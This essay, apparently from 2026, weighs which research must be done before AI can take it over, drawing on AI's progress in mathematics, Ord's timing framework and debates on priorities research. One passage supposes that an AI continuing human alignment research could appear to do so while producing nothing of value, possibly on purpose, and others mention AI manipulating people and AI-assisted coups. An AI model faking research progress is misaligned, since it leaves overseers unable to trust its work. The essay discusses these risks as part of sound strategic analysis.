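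OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about those without such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results, according to Engadget's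 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Even with those reservations, AI improved quickly at mathematics during 2026. In February, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a test called First Proof, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On a second set in June, the best model got six or seven out of ten basically right, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher during 2026. A poor result in philosophy today would therefore be weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

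The manuscripts also raise the possibility that AI can choose good questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, because they were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, question-finding may not remain a human task for long, at least in mathematics.

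But even a formal proof leaves work for people. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper's argument, though Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. More generally, Epoch AI points out that someone has to state the problem correctly in Lean. A computer can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to check that the statement matches the problem they care about.

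### Why checkable work may come first

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A program can score code by running tests on it, or a Lean proof by checking each step, and can do so millions of times. Nobody can score a million essays on whether future people matter as much as present ones, because experts would need hours for each and would then disagree.

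Expert judgment is noisy even in machine learning, where experiments settle some disputes. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

An easy way to check answers also helps once the model is in use. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in 20 attempts. Sixty attempts then have about a 95% chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and a perfect checker would find it. On average, those attempts will produce three correct answers and 57 wrong ones. If the only check is a reader who accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, she will accept an average of 2.4 correct answers and 11.4 wrong ones. Only about one in six of the answers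 she accepts will be right, and further attempts will give her more to read without improving that ratio.

This could change if AI became a reliable judge of research. Kirgis and colleagues think such a judge could drive quick progress, and the AI reviewers in their test found many of the right faults. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the test whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Training AI against a flawed judge could also make its essays more persuasive but no sounder. Reasoning skills learned from mathematics and code might also carry over to philosophy, in which case AI would need less direct training on philosophical work.

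### What this order means for slow research

If checkable work does come first, many slow projects will split into parts that AI can take over at different times.

| Kind of research | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Proofs; experiments on existing models | Whether the assumptions will hold for much stronger systems |
| Comparing causes and grants | Data, arithmetic and reproductions of earlier studies | How to weigh unlike benefits; which indirect effects to include |
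| AI strategy | Short-range forecasts, once the events have happened | Long-range forecasts; advice about situations that never arise |
| Moral philosophy | Whether a conclusion follows from precisely stated premises | Which premises to accept |
| Digital minds | Measurements of how a system behaves and works inside | Whether those measurements are evidence of experience |
| Founding a field | Literature searches and teaching materials | Which questions and people to back; how to earn trust |

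Some work in alignment theory and moral philosophy looks like work AI could soon do. In population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, a philosopher might try to prove that no theory can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. An AI system may soon be able to find and check that proof, so she would do better to first work out which conditions belong in the theorem and which one to give up if they conflict. Likewise, an alignment theorist could postpone a long proof and first check whether its definitions describe any system a company might build.

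AI could greatly reduce the work of building a spreadsheet to compare causes, but people might still have to judge the numbers that most affect the result. For example, an agent could collect every published estimate of what a pandemic would cost, but the result may still depend mostly on how much weight the funder gives to people who don't exist yet. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but sometimes too late to help. Someone can score a prediction about next month's AI releases within weeks, whereas the outcome needed to train an AI on a prediction about 2040, and to justify trusting it, may come after the decision.

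Founding a field depends least on AI's research ability. AI can write papers and course materials, but the founders still have to persuade students, universities and funders to join, which takes time.

The order also affects how much AI help would reduce the value of today's work. If returns are logarithmic, a hundredfold increase in the total work on a topic leaves today's work with about 1% of its value. But if people can reliably judge only a tenth of the new material and have to ignore the rest, the useful increase is about tenfold, and today's work keeps about 10% of its value. Mathematicians are already struggling to read the October manuscripts, even though a computer can check many of the proofs. Philosophers would have no equivalent of Lean to help them choose which arguments to read.

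### The result that would matter most

None of the results above tests AI on moral philosophy, strategy or comparing causes. The case for deferring would change most if AI agents passed a test like Kirgis and colleagues' in those fields repeatedly, since graders are too inconsistent for a single success to mean much. Researchers would take the central questions from perhaps 20 unpublished papers and have agents write papers answering them. Expert graders would then read the agents' papers mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which, and judge whether each should change a belief or a decision.

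Suppose a philosopher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will supersede her topic before anyone needs the answer. She gives agents a 60% chance of passing such a test by the end of 2027 if AI will supersede the topic in time, and a 10% chance if it won't. A pass would raise her 50% estimate to about 86%, and a failure would lower it to about 31%. At her current estimate, Ord's discount leaves work on the topic with about half its value. That share would fall to about 15% after a pass and rise to about 70% after a failure. If she is three times as useful on this topic as on her best urgent one, she should switch after a pass and carry on after a failure.

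Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more machine-learning papers with newer models. Success would be weaker evidence that AI can do philosophy, but the test would show whether agents had learned to abandon a bad approach and start again.

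## Identifying research that loses its value if postponed

Even if AI becomes good at philosophy and strategy within a few years, some of its answers will come too late to be useful. Long before they expected such AI so soon, effective altruists were asking which work has to be done early. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

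Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another danger was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation.

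Course setting, which means finding and switching to a better direction, is more valuable when done early because it redirects all the work that follows. A movement that is training specialists in one danger when it needs generalists loses less if it finds out in its second year than in its tenth. Much priorities research is an attempt at course setting.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in skill, influence or efficiency that takes little to maintain. An organisation can also improve itself by becoming less likely to collapse. A student who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 40.

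Growth means doing work now that produces more work later. Ord estimated that invested money could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later on. A movement's growth levels off once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and one that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

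Serial depth is the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Even with more builders, a crew can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may be similar. Ord was least certain of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he didn't know how to weigh an early start against the risk of working on the wrong problem.

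He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If so, an hour spent on growth instead of specific research could be a hundred times as valuable. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

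This advice relied on Ord's forecast that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

### The same framework with a few years left

Ord didn't say how his estimates would change with a shorter horizon. For a rough idea, suppose that both factors of ten compound at a steady rate over 25 years. Each factor over five years is then the fifth root of its 25-year value.

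| Years until most of the risk | Value of specific research now, compared with later | Value of growth or course setting now | Advantage of growth or course setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 times |
| 12 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 9 times |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.7 times |

Fixed delays further reduce the advantage of growth. If a new recruit needs two years of training, a five-year horizon leaves only three years of useful work, and the advantage falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. With a three-year horizon, it falls to about 0.6, so direct work produces more.

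Ord's reasoning thus leads to different advice when the horizon is short. In 2014 he expected the best career advice to change over the decades from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally to specialist technical work. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years is already in the last stage, but someone who shares Ord's current median of 2038 has about 12 years, and the ninefold advantage in the table leaves plenty of room for growth. According to Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview, Ord favours a balanced portfolio.

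Quick course setting keeps more of its value than growth does when time is short. With five years left, a three-month study of priorities leaves 95% of that time to act on its findings, whereas a four-year study leaves only 20%. There are also many more people and much more money to redirect than in 2014, so each year of better direction is worth more.

Ord later added, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, that some direct work should start early as a hedge even when the danger is probably distant, because a danger that comes early will be more neglected.

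The original advice may not have been right even for its own decade. Toby Tremlett promoted the essay again on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026 and asked whether the movement should have invested more in growth and less in research. One reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent needed for big problems, and that people had several times taken resources away from growth projects that were working. That is one person's impression, and it shows how hard the framework is to test even with hindsight.

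### Why some concrete work should come early anyway

Ord allowed for early research on specific risks when it served one of the other effects. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, or to raise money and keep supporters interested.

A commenter on the 2014 essay went further, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research rather than people who like to talk about it. Concrete work also teaches things that abstract planning can't, much as a software team learns by building something small and seeing how it fails. And a movement that waits for the ideal moment may disband or lose its members' interest before then. The commenter added that an excellent AI researcher should probably do AI research, even when movement building is more valuable on average.

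These are good reasons for a moral philosopher to write one careful paper on digital minds before designing a ten-year programme. She would learn from it whether she can make progress and whether anyone wants to join her. These reasons give less support for the remaining nine years of work, because most of the learning and recruiting benefits come from having some concrete work to show.

### Four ways that waiting can be costly

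Postponed research can lose its value by arriving after the decision it was meant to inform. Suppose an AI company will decide in 2028 whether to permanently delete its old models, and AI will be able to tell in 2030 whether those models had interests worth protecting. Without research, the company has a 50% chance of choosing well. Human research before the decision could raise that to 60%, and AI research could raise it to 95% if it were available in time. If choosing well is worth 100 units, the human research is worth 10 units, and the AI research is worth nothing for this decision because it comes two years too late.

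Ideas also need time to spread. If a government will vote on a treaty in 2032 and needs three years to accept the idea behind it, the research must be finished by 2029. AI could cut that research from five years to a month without helping the government accept the idea any faster. *Which questions can't we punt?* warns against assuming that everyone will soon defer to strategic advice from AI, and suggests that coalitions formed early may last well into the transition. A commenter on the paper saw value in studying a topic before the public notices it, since people may first notice it for misleading reasons.

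A third loss arises when people can't undo an early choice. Suppose a bad rule does 10 units of harm a year, and AI finds the mistake after two years. If people can then change the rule, the total harm is 20 units. If the rule stays in force for 50 years, the total is 500 units, so getting it right at the start would prevent 25 times as much harm. Another of the paper's commenters worried that people who talk constantly to one widely used AI might drop customs and moral views that it discourages, and that nobody may be able to bring them back.

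But keeping a choice open sometimes takes less work than answering the question behind it. The company in the first example could store its old models until 2030. It would then only need to establish that deletion is irreversible and that the models might matter, which could take only weeks. A researcher with a long project on an irreversible choice should first check whether a short memo could delay that choice.

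Finally, postponed research can finish too late if it has serial depth, meaning that it takes many successive steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of working out how beings with vastly different abilities could live together in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until late in the transition, but finding it could take new theory and so many steps that people have to begin now.

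Suppose an inquiry has eight stages that must be done in order, each lasting six months. It takes four years with ten researchers or with a thousand, so running more copies of an AI system wouldn't shorten it, but faster thinking would. If each stage consists of five months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments or replies, and AI could cut the thinking to a week, the whole inquiry would take about ten months. Serial depth is therefore a strong reason to start now only if much of the time is spent on something other than thinking. It is a weaker reason in moral philosophy, where most of the work is thinking, unless AI stays poor at philosophy.

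Collecting data about slow processes is the clearest case of research that loses value if postponed. A commenter on an essay about AI timelines pointed out that research on ageing consists largely of following slow changes, and that the more data people collect now, the easier it will be for AI to take over the research. Similarly, measuring how public attitudes to AI change between 2027 and 2030 requires a survey in 2027, which no later AI system can run retroactively.

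### Whether urgent research can succeed

Research that would lose its value if postponed may still be infeasible. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists eight problems that would remain if people solved alignment, including AI welfare, animal welfare, permanent mass unemployment, the gradual loss of human power and moral error. Dickens doesn't expect research to solve them within a decade, because people have made very little progress on comparable philosophical problems in 300 years. He adds that most projects address only one of the problems, although failure on any of them could be catastrophic.

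Suppose each of the eight problems has an independent 50% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving them all is then about 0.4%. A researcher who completely solved one would raise it to about 0.8%, while raising the chance for each problem from 50% to 60% would bring it to about 1.7%. Dickens therefore prefers work that helps with all eight at once. His first choice is a pause in frontier AI development, though he doubts that people can achieve one.

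The conclusion assumes that failing to solve any one of the problems would ruin the whole future. If each failure would spoil only part of it, solving one problem would save that part even if the others went unsolved. Research can also help without solving a problem, as the memo about stored models shows. One reader who was researching the concentration of power replied that they wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring it about, while they could see some ways to reduce the problem they were working on.

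Dickens has a stronger argument about adoption. He says nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. AI companies would likewise have to choose to use any good ideas about post-alignment problems, and he thinks they mostly ignore these problems, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic. A researcher who expects a decision in 2028 therefore needs some reason to think the people making it will listen.

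### Unfinished research as guidance for AI

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that alignment research that might take humans decades might still help the AI systems that take it over, even if people can't finish it in time. Once AI systems can do research, somebody will have to decide what they should work on. If human researchers have already developed a line of work, people can instruct the AI to continue it. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what is worth studying.

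Nesov has in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. He argues that partial progress on them is valuable even if transformative AI is only months away, so a project may be worth starting when the chance that humans will finish it is close to zero.

The strength of this argument depends on how useful an unfinished research agenda is. One commenter agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten. The commenter also warned that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will still matter.

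It also depends on whether anyone will use the agenda. Suppose a complete theory would be worth 100 units, and AI researchers would have a 30% chance of completing it in time without the agenda and a 40% chance if they used it. If they were certain to use it, the agenda would be worth 10 units, which fits the commenter's factor of ten. If the chance of use were only one in four, it would be worth 2.5 units. A theorist whose best alternative is worth 5 units should continue only if she thinks the chance of use is above one half.

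Nesov's readers disagreed about who would make this choice. One expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they trust, to make it, and concluded that researchers should build credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would help. Another thought company leaders would hardly matter, because several companies have nearly equal models and outside researchers can direct the AI themselves as long as one of those companies sells access.

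Others replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could speed it up, and might stop selling their best models because of the danger of misuse. If progress became very fast, a 90-day delay in access could also leave outsiders with far weaker systems. An unpopular agenda can survive if outsiders have good access, but if they don't, a theorist who has no contact with an AI company may produce work that nobody uses.

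Another reader objected that the AI expected to do this research would itself be misaligned. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considers automated alignment research especially important, pays particular attention to how hard it is to evaluate. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, an AI could appear to continue their agenda while producing nothing of value, by accident or on purpose.

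This affects which parts of an agenda are worth finishing first. Definitions, records of failed approaches and tests that a correct answer must pass would help people check what an AI produces, even if the AI ignored the original theory. A long proof within the theory is less useful, because AI will probably be good at finding proofs. Nesov's argument is therefore stronger for a theorist who can spend six months writing down what her field has learned than for one who plans to carry on as usual and hand over whatever exists at the end.

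### Making hidden problems visible before leaders decide

In some cases the people in charge don't know that there is a question to answer. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls into a common blind spot. He argues as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while they can see that a legible problem remains unsolved.
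2. They may well deploy it despite an illegible problem, because they don't know that the problem is there.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. So work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Dai gives examples in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025): power that people gain from AI could corrupt their values, AI could manipulate people without anyone intending it, and AI could remain bad at philosophy while people rely on it for moral advice. Explaining such problems is often slow conceptual work. Under Dai's argument, this work can't wait for better AI, because it is meant to affect the decision to deploy that AI.

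The third step can turn a useful project into a harmful one, but only if leaving the problem unsolved is likely enough to delay deployment. Suppose solving a legible problem removes two percentage points of risk, and an extra year before deployment would remove three by giving people time to notice other dangers. If the unsolved problem is certain to delay deployment by a year, solving it increases risk by one point overall. If the chance of that delay is one in four, solving it reduces risk by 1.25 points (2 − 0.25 × 3). The work is harmful only when the chance is above two thirds.

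Several objections to Dai are, in effect, that the chance is usually low. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another discussed Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's argument, and said that without his help the company's description of how its models should behave would be worse, but dangerous AI would arrive just as fast.

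Dai answers the first kind of objection by restricting his argument to problems that are likely to delay deployment. That preserves his warning about solving those problems. But if few problems would delay deployment even when leaders understand them, making an illegible problem legible also achieves less. Its value then depends on leaders doing something short of stopping deployment, such as funding research or adding a safeguard.

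The commenter who discussed Carlsmith also thought that safety work is often most productive once a problem is legible, because people can then test solutions on real systems. This is Ord's point about nearsightedness, and it favours waiting. The argument applies much better to a fault that engineers can reproduce in a model than to a philosophical mistake that no experiment would reveal.

Other readers doubted that the illegible problems have to be solved before advanced AI exists. One argued that most of the philosophical ones could wait if people built a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it. This reader accepted that this raises the question of who would do the correcting, since public pressure might replace a right answer with a wrong one. A commenter on Dai's list proposed ranking problems by the most plausible story of how leaving them unsolved could lead to catastrophe.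 If people have tried for years to find such a story and failed, the problem may be obscure because it isn't very important.

One commenter objected that AI companies would refuse even a complete solution to ethics, because markets punish companies that act on it. Dai is unsure how far such conflicts between ethics and commercial incentives are mistakes that argument could correct. He has some hope of reaching people who are easier to persuade, such as those who design AI advisers, but admits that his own efforts have had little reach beyond the forum LessWrong. He would measure success by how many decision makers come to understand a problem, which is hard for a philosopher to achieve when most of their readers are other philosophers.

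### Questions to ask about a project

A researcher can use these questions to tell whether a project would lose its value if postponed. A good answer to one of the first six may be enough, unless the answer to the seventh rules the project out.

1. Which decision would the result inform, who will make it, and when? A project on whether to delete old AI models has an answer. A project on how to divide up galaxies probably doesn't have one for many years.
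2. How long would those people need to understand the result and act on it? Subtract that time from the date of the decision to get the real deadline.
3. What would it cost to change the decision later? If the cost is small, the question can probably wait. If it is large, ask whether people could postpone the decision instead.
4. Which steps depend on something other than thinking, such as collecting data over several years or earning people's trust? Start those first, and consider leaving the analysis to AI.
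5. If the project stopped halfway, who would give the notes to an AI system, and what could it do with them that it couldn't do without them? "Someone" is a poor answer to the first part.
6. Would the work change what a well-meaning AI company does? A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* quotes a version of this question from a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He imagines a company that is about to deploy transformative AI and is handling alignment as sensibly as it can, and asks what technical research done now would improve its plan.
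7. What is the smallest version that would still help, and how soon could it be ready? If a decision is two years away and even the smallest useful version takes four, the project can't affect that decision, however much depends on it.

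## Sorting priorities research by the decisions it informs

People usually defend priorities research as a field, without saying who would use a given result or when. They argue that some causes do far more good per dollar than others, that few people have studied which ones, and that a finding can redirect other people's money and careers.

### The classic case for the field

Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, made an early version of this case in 2013 and 2014, which *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* (2020) summarises. He expected some causes to be orders of magnitude better than others and thought nobody should be confident yet about which. People had researched the question so little that he thought more work would probably help, and that a failed attempt would at least show why the question was hard. Kokotajlo (2020) adds that a few efforts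 may also do enormous harm, which partly strengthens and partly complicates the case for comparing causes.

The third premise was already plausible when the Global Priorities Institute published *GPI research agenda version 2.1*. By then, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made about 1,000 grants worth more than $1.1 billion, and 80,000 Hours had tracked thousands of people who significantly changed their career plans because of its research and advice.

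In Pablo Stafforini's interview *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* (2014), Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if donating to his best guess ten years later did several times as much good as donating to his best guess that day. He concluded that donors should save their money or, better still, pay for research and experiments that would help people learn faster where to give. He considered three reasons to give immediately: good deeds compound, some of today's problems will disappear, and other thoughtful donors will take the best opportunities. He found the third fairly compelling, but thought that all three together mattered less than how much people would learn. In *The best reason to give later* (2013), he had already argued that effective altruists would do better to put the great majority of their donations toward learning or saving.

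Benjamin Todd was similarly optimistic in 80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important* (2020). He saw the research as at least a multiplier on everything else effective altruists did, and by then they were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year and thousands of them were in direct work. AI safety had also grown popular while priorities research had not, so an extra researcher could add more to priorities research. And he had become more sympathetic to patient longtermism, the view that people who care about the far future should save much of their money for later, partly because he now thought very short AI timelines were less likely.

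The London organiser was disappointed with the results, because malaria nets and AI research were still at the top of everyone's list after nearly a decade. The organiser scored the movement's work on five kinds of research, such as how to prioritise with political power instead of money, and gave it 28% overall. The score could be low because people had neglected the work, or because they had tried and found it hard. According to 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research*, an important weakness of the field is that it is hard to tell when researchers are making progress.

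### Which premises short timelines weaken

The first premise still holds under short timelines, since causes can differ just as much in a world with five years left. But short timelines weaken the case for waiting. Christiano named a steep discount rate as the main reason to give now, and a high chance that AI arrives before the money is given has a similar effect. If a donor's best guess in ten years will be three times as good as today's, waiting is worth about 1.8 times as much as giving now on Ord's forecast, but only 0.8 times as much on Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast. These figures assume that saved money is worthless once transformative AI arrives.

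The multiplier on other people's resources also shrinks when timelines are short. Todd noted that what matters is the size of the community over its whole future, and that today's discoveries only bring later ones forward. Suppose a funder spends $300 million a year, and a two-year study costing $5 million has a 10% chance of moving 5% of that money to grants twice as good, which would add $15 million of value a year. If the funder's choices matter for 20 years, the study can improve 18 years of grants, for an expected gain of $27 million. If they matter for only five years, the expected gain is $4.5 million, which doesn't cover the study's cost. A three-month study with the same chance of success would gain about $7 million in the five-year case and would probably be much cheaper.

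If AI systems may soon answer a question, the fact that it is neglected is also a weaker reason to study it now. But the people who control large budgets will still make choices before then, and they will need advice.

Timelines can also change the ranking of causes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user supposed a 0.5% annual chance of nuclear war. The chance of a war before transformative AI is then 22% if AI is 50 years away and 7% if it is 15 years away. The user concluded that short timelines make every other danger less important. This assumes that work on those dangers stops mattering once AI arrives. Another user thought this assumption was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely. People who campaigned for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the industrial revolution had effects that outlasted it.

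### How little of the work compares causes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors on animals, global health and AI, sorted prioritisation research into three types in 2025 and estimated how many people work on each. Cause prioritisation ranks broad problems, such as AI risk and global health. Within-cause prioritisation ranks ways of working on one problem. Cross-cause prioritisation compares specific projects that address different problems, such as a malaria programme and an AI safety project.

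| Organisation | Cause staff | Within-cause staff | Cross-cause staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 | 59 | 0 |
| GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 1.9 | 30.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 15.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Five others | 0.4 | 33 | 0 |
| Total, in full-time equivalents | 19.5 (9%) | 198.1 (89%) | 3.9 (2%) |

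The Global Priorities Institute, which closed in July 2025, supplied about four fifths of the cause prioritisation. 80,000 Hours had about three people comparing causes and one comparing projects across causes. Rethink Priorities counted all five members of its research team as working within a single cause after it decided to concentrate on AI.

The count probably exaggerates the imbalance. Open Philanthropy's 59 include about 45 grantmakers, and the figure for the Centre for the Governance of AI covers nearly all its research, much of which doesn't rank anything. Without those two groups, within-cause work would still account for about 84% of the total.

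The split also depends on how causes are divided. A commenter mentioned Will MacAskill's suggestion that effective altruists treat AI character, AI welfare and AI-enabled coups, among others, as separate causes. A study that ranks them is cause prioritisation if they are separate causes, but within-cause work if AI is a single cause. The researchers agreed that such cases are hard to classify, but said that a movement which never looked outside one area would have given up on cause prioritisation in an important sense.

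They think effective altruists may be "radically misallocating" their research effort and should do more of the two rarer types, though they don't propose an ideal split. Specialists within one cause can use shared measures and detailed data, but they may perfect a programme that does much less good than work in another field. The researchers also recommend doing more quick reviews of causes when technology is changing fast. Such reviews suit short timelines better than a long research programme.

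The imbalance alone doesn't show that people are misallocating effort, because every grant needs its own assessment, while one good comparison of causes can guide many grantmakers. Rethink Priorities also stands to benefit from more demand for comparing projects across causes, since it employs most of the people who do that work.

### Three arguments that AI makes other work pointless

In July 2025, the same team, including Hayley Clatterbuck, examined the increasingly common claim that AI makes work on other causes useless or nearly useless. People working on those causes had told the team that they doubted their own projects for this reason, and potential funders had expressed similar doubts.

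The first argument is that aligned AI will solve the problems anyway. The team replies that five years of better lives are valuable even if AI takes over afterwards, and that the same reasoning would also justify leaving AI safety to AI. Many problems also need more than a clever solution. Excellent HIV drugs exist, but political changes in the United States have cut off much of the money and infrastructure that get them to patients.

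To judge whether AI will solve a problem, the team suggests asking how many different obstacles there are, which of them AI can help overcome, and whether opponents of a solution will use AI too. Nobody will use AI to block efforts against malaria, but meat companies can use it to make factory farming more profitable, and an AI that shares most people's values might not object to doing so.

A commenter challenged the team's claim that building a cultured-meat industry would take years after AI had invented a cheap process. The commenter argued that it might take only a couple of years, because AI could skip much of the usual development and rich investors could pay for many factories at once. The team conceded the point and said the main barriers were probably social and legal.

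Research is easier to hand over to AI than campaigning is, but the team doubts that AI will "solve philosophy". Very intelligent people have argued about morality for millennia, which suggests that a lack of intelligence isn't the whole problem. This history is an equally good reason to doubt that a few more years of human work will settle moral questions.

The second argument is that misaligned AI would kill everyone and so make other work irrelevant. The team points out that nuclear war could do much the same, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war would. A 10% chance of catastrophe still leaves other work with 90% of its value. People would also survive in some bad futures, such as permanent totalitarian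 rule or a world with far more factory farming, and work in other fields might help prevent those.

The third argument is that AI will change the world so much that present plans will no longer apply, so people should save their resources until things settle down. The team replies that some knowledge will probably last, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer. A field that stops work may also lose its experts. And if nobody can foresee AI's effects, plans for AI safety face the same problem.

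The team adds that when people have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan as the best option. This is the weakest of the replies, because a plan usually depends on particular laws, companies and prices, so a large random change is more likely to spoil it than improve it.

All three arguments treat AI's arrival as one event that decides everything else, whereas the team expects many changes spread over time. The team cites Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government would come before the century ended, unless something quite unforeseeable happened. But one wrong forecast about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, which could change far more than warfare.

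Several readers thought the team had asked too easy a question, because a project can keep most of its value and still be much worse than the best work on AI. One reader worried that people would ask whether AI had made their work useless, when they should ask whether they could do something with substantially more impact. Anyone can answer the first question without looking at alternatives, and almost any decent project passes that test. The same reader thought it would be surprising if the most important causes were nearly the same with short timelines as with long ones. The team replied that overall cost-effectiveness was too big a question for one essay, and acknowledged that correcting one mistake might encourage the opposite one.

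Another reader suggested a milder rule, discounting the value of other work by 50–90% because of AI. Clatterbuck replied that AI can also raise a project's value by making a problem worse or a decision more important. For example, controls on the ingredients for biological weapons may achieve little while most would-be attackers don't know how to use them. If AI supplies that knowledge, the controls become much more useful. A flat discount would lower the estimated value of these projects even though AI had made them more important.

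### Finding the person who will use the result

Judging projects individually requires knowing who will use each result, for what decision, and when. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* describes how different organisations can get research used. A large funder can use it to allocate its own money, an academic can publish it, and 80,000 Hours can pass it on to its readers. A new research group must first build an audience or persuade another organisation to use its work. The London organiser suggests that such a group get a large funder to promise in advance to use the research. With a short deadline, that promise could help more than a better research method, because the group would not have to spend time finding a user afterwards.

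### A comparison for new donors

Marcus Davis, head of Rethink Priorities, expected many major new donors to begin exploring effective giving in 2026. The Cross-Cause Fund says that everyone is discussing what the new money could do, but few are discussing how to decide where it goes. For a donor who has made a fortune from AI and wants to give away $100 million next year, the test has a clear answer: the donor will choose between a handful of options within months.

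This is the strongest of the five cases for continuing, if the donor is still open to changing their mind. If a comparison has a one in five chance of moving a tenth of the money to projects twice as good, it does as much good, on average, as donating another $2 million. The donor's first choice may also shape later ones, because they will hire specialists and make commitments based on it.

The researcher should narrow the work to what that donor can use. Rethink Priorities' researchers have found it very hard to fit every relevant consideration into a single model. A three-month study could instead compare six projects and show which assumptions change their ranking. The organisation's Moral Parliament tool can help by showing donors how a budget would be divided under different moral views. The work should stop if the donor has already settled on one cause, or if the answer would come after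 the donor has given the money. Davis acknowledges that even rigorous research has little influence without outreach and the right partners.

People who think AI outweighs every other problem would rank only AI projects, without comparing them with other causes. Others would include animals and global health because they are unsure whether money spent on AI does much good, or whether it does harm. Donors may also disagree about how much money to save for later. Christiano's argument favours saving some while the donor learns more, but saving becomes less attractive the sooner the donor expects transformative AI.

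### A study of which AI risks come first

Safety funders, AI companies and government agencies repeatedly decide which dangers to work on, so a study that ranks those dangers by priority can affect the next budget and be updated for the one after. That is a reason to continue this research, and it fits the advice of Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues to concentrate on the early part of the transition.

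The study needs to estimate how long each defence takes to prepare as well as when each danger will appear. Suppose AI can give dangerous help with biological weapons from 2029 and the defence takes one year, while AI-assisted coups become possible in 2031 and the defence takes four years. Work on preventing coups then has to start in 2027, a year before work on the biological weapons defence, even though coups become possible later.

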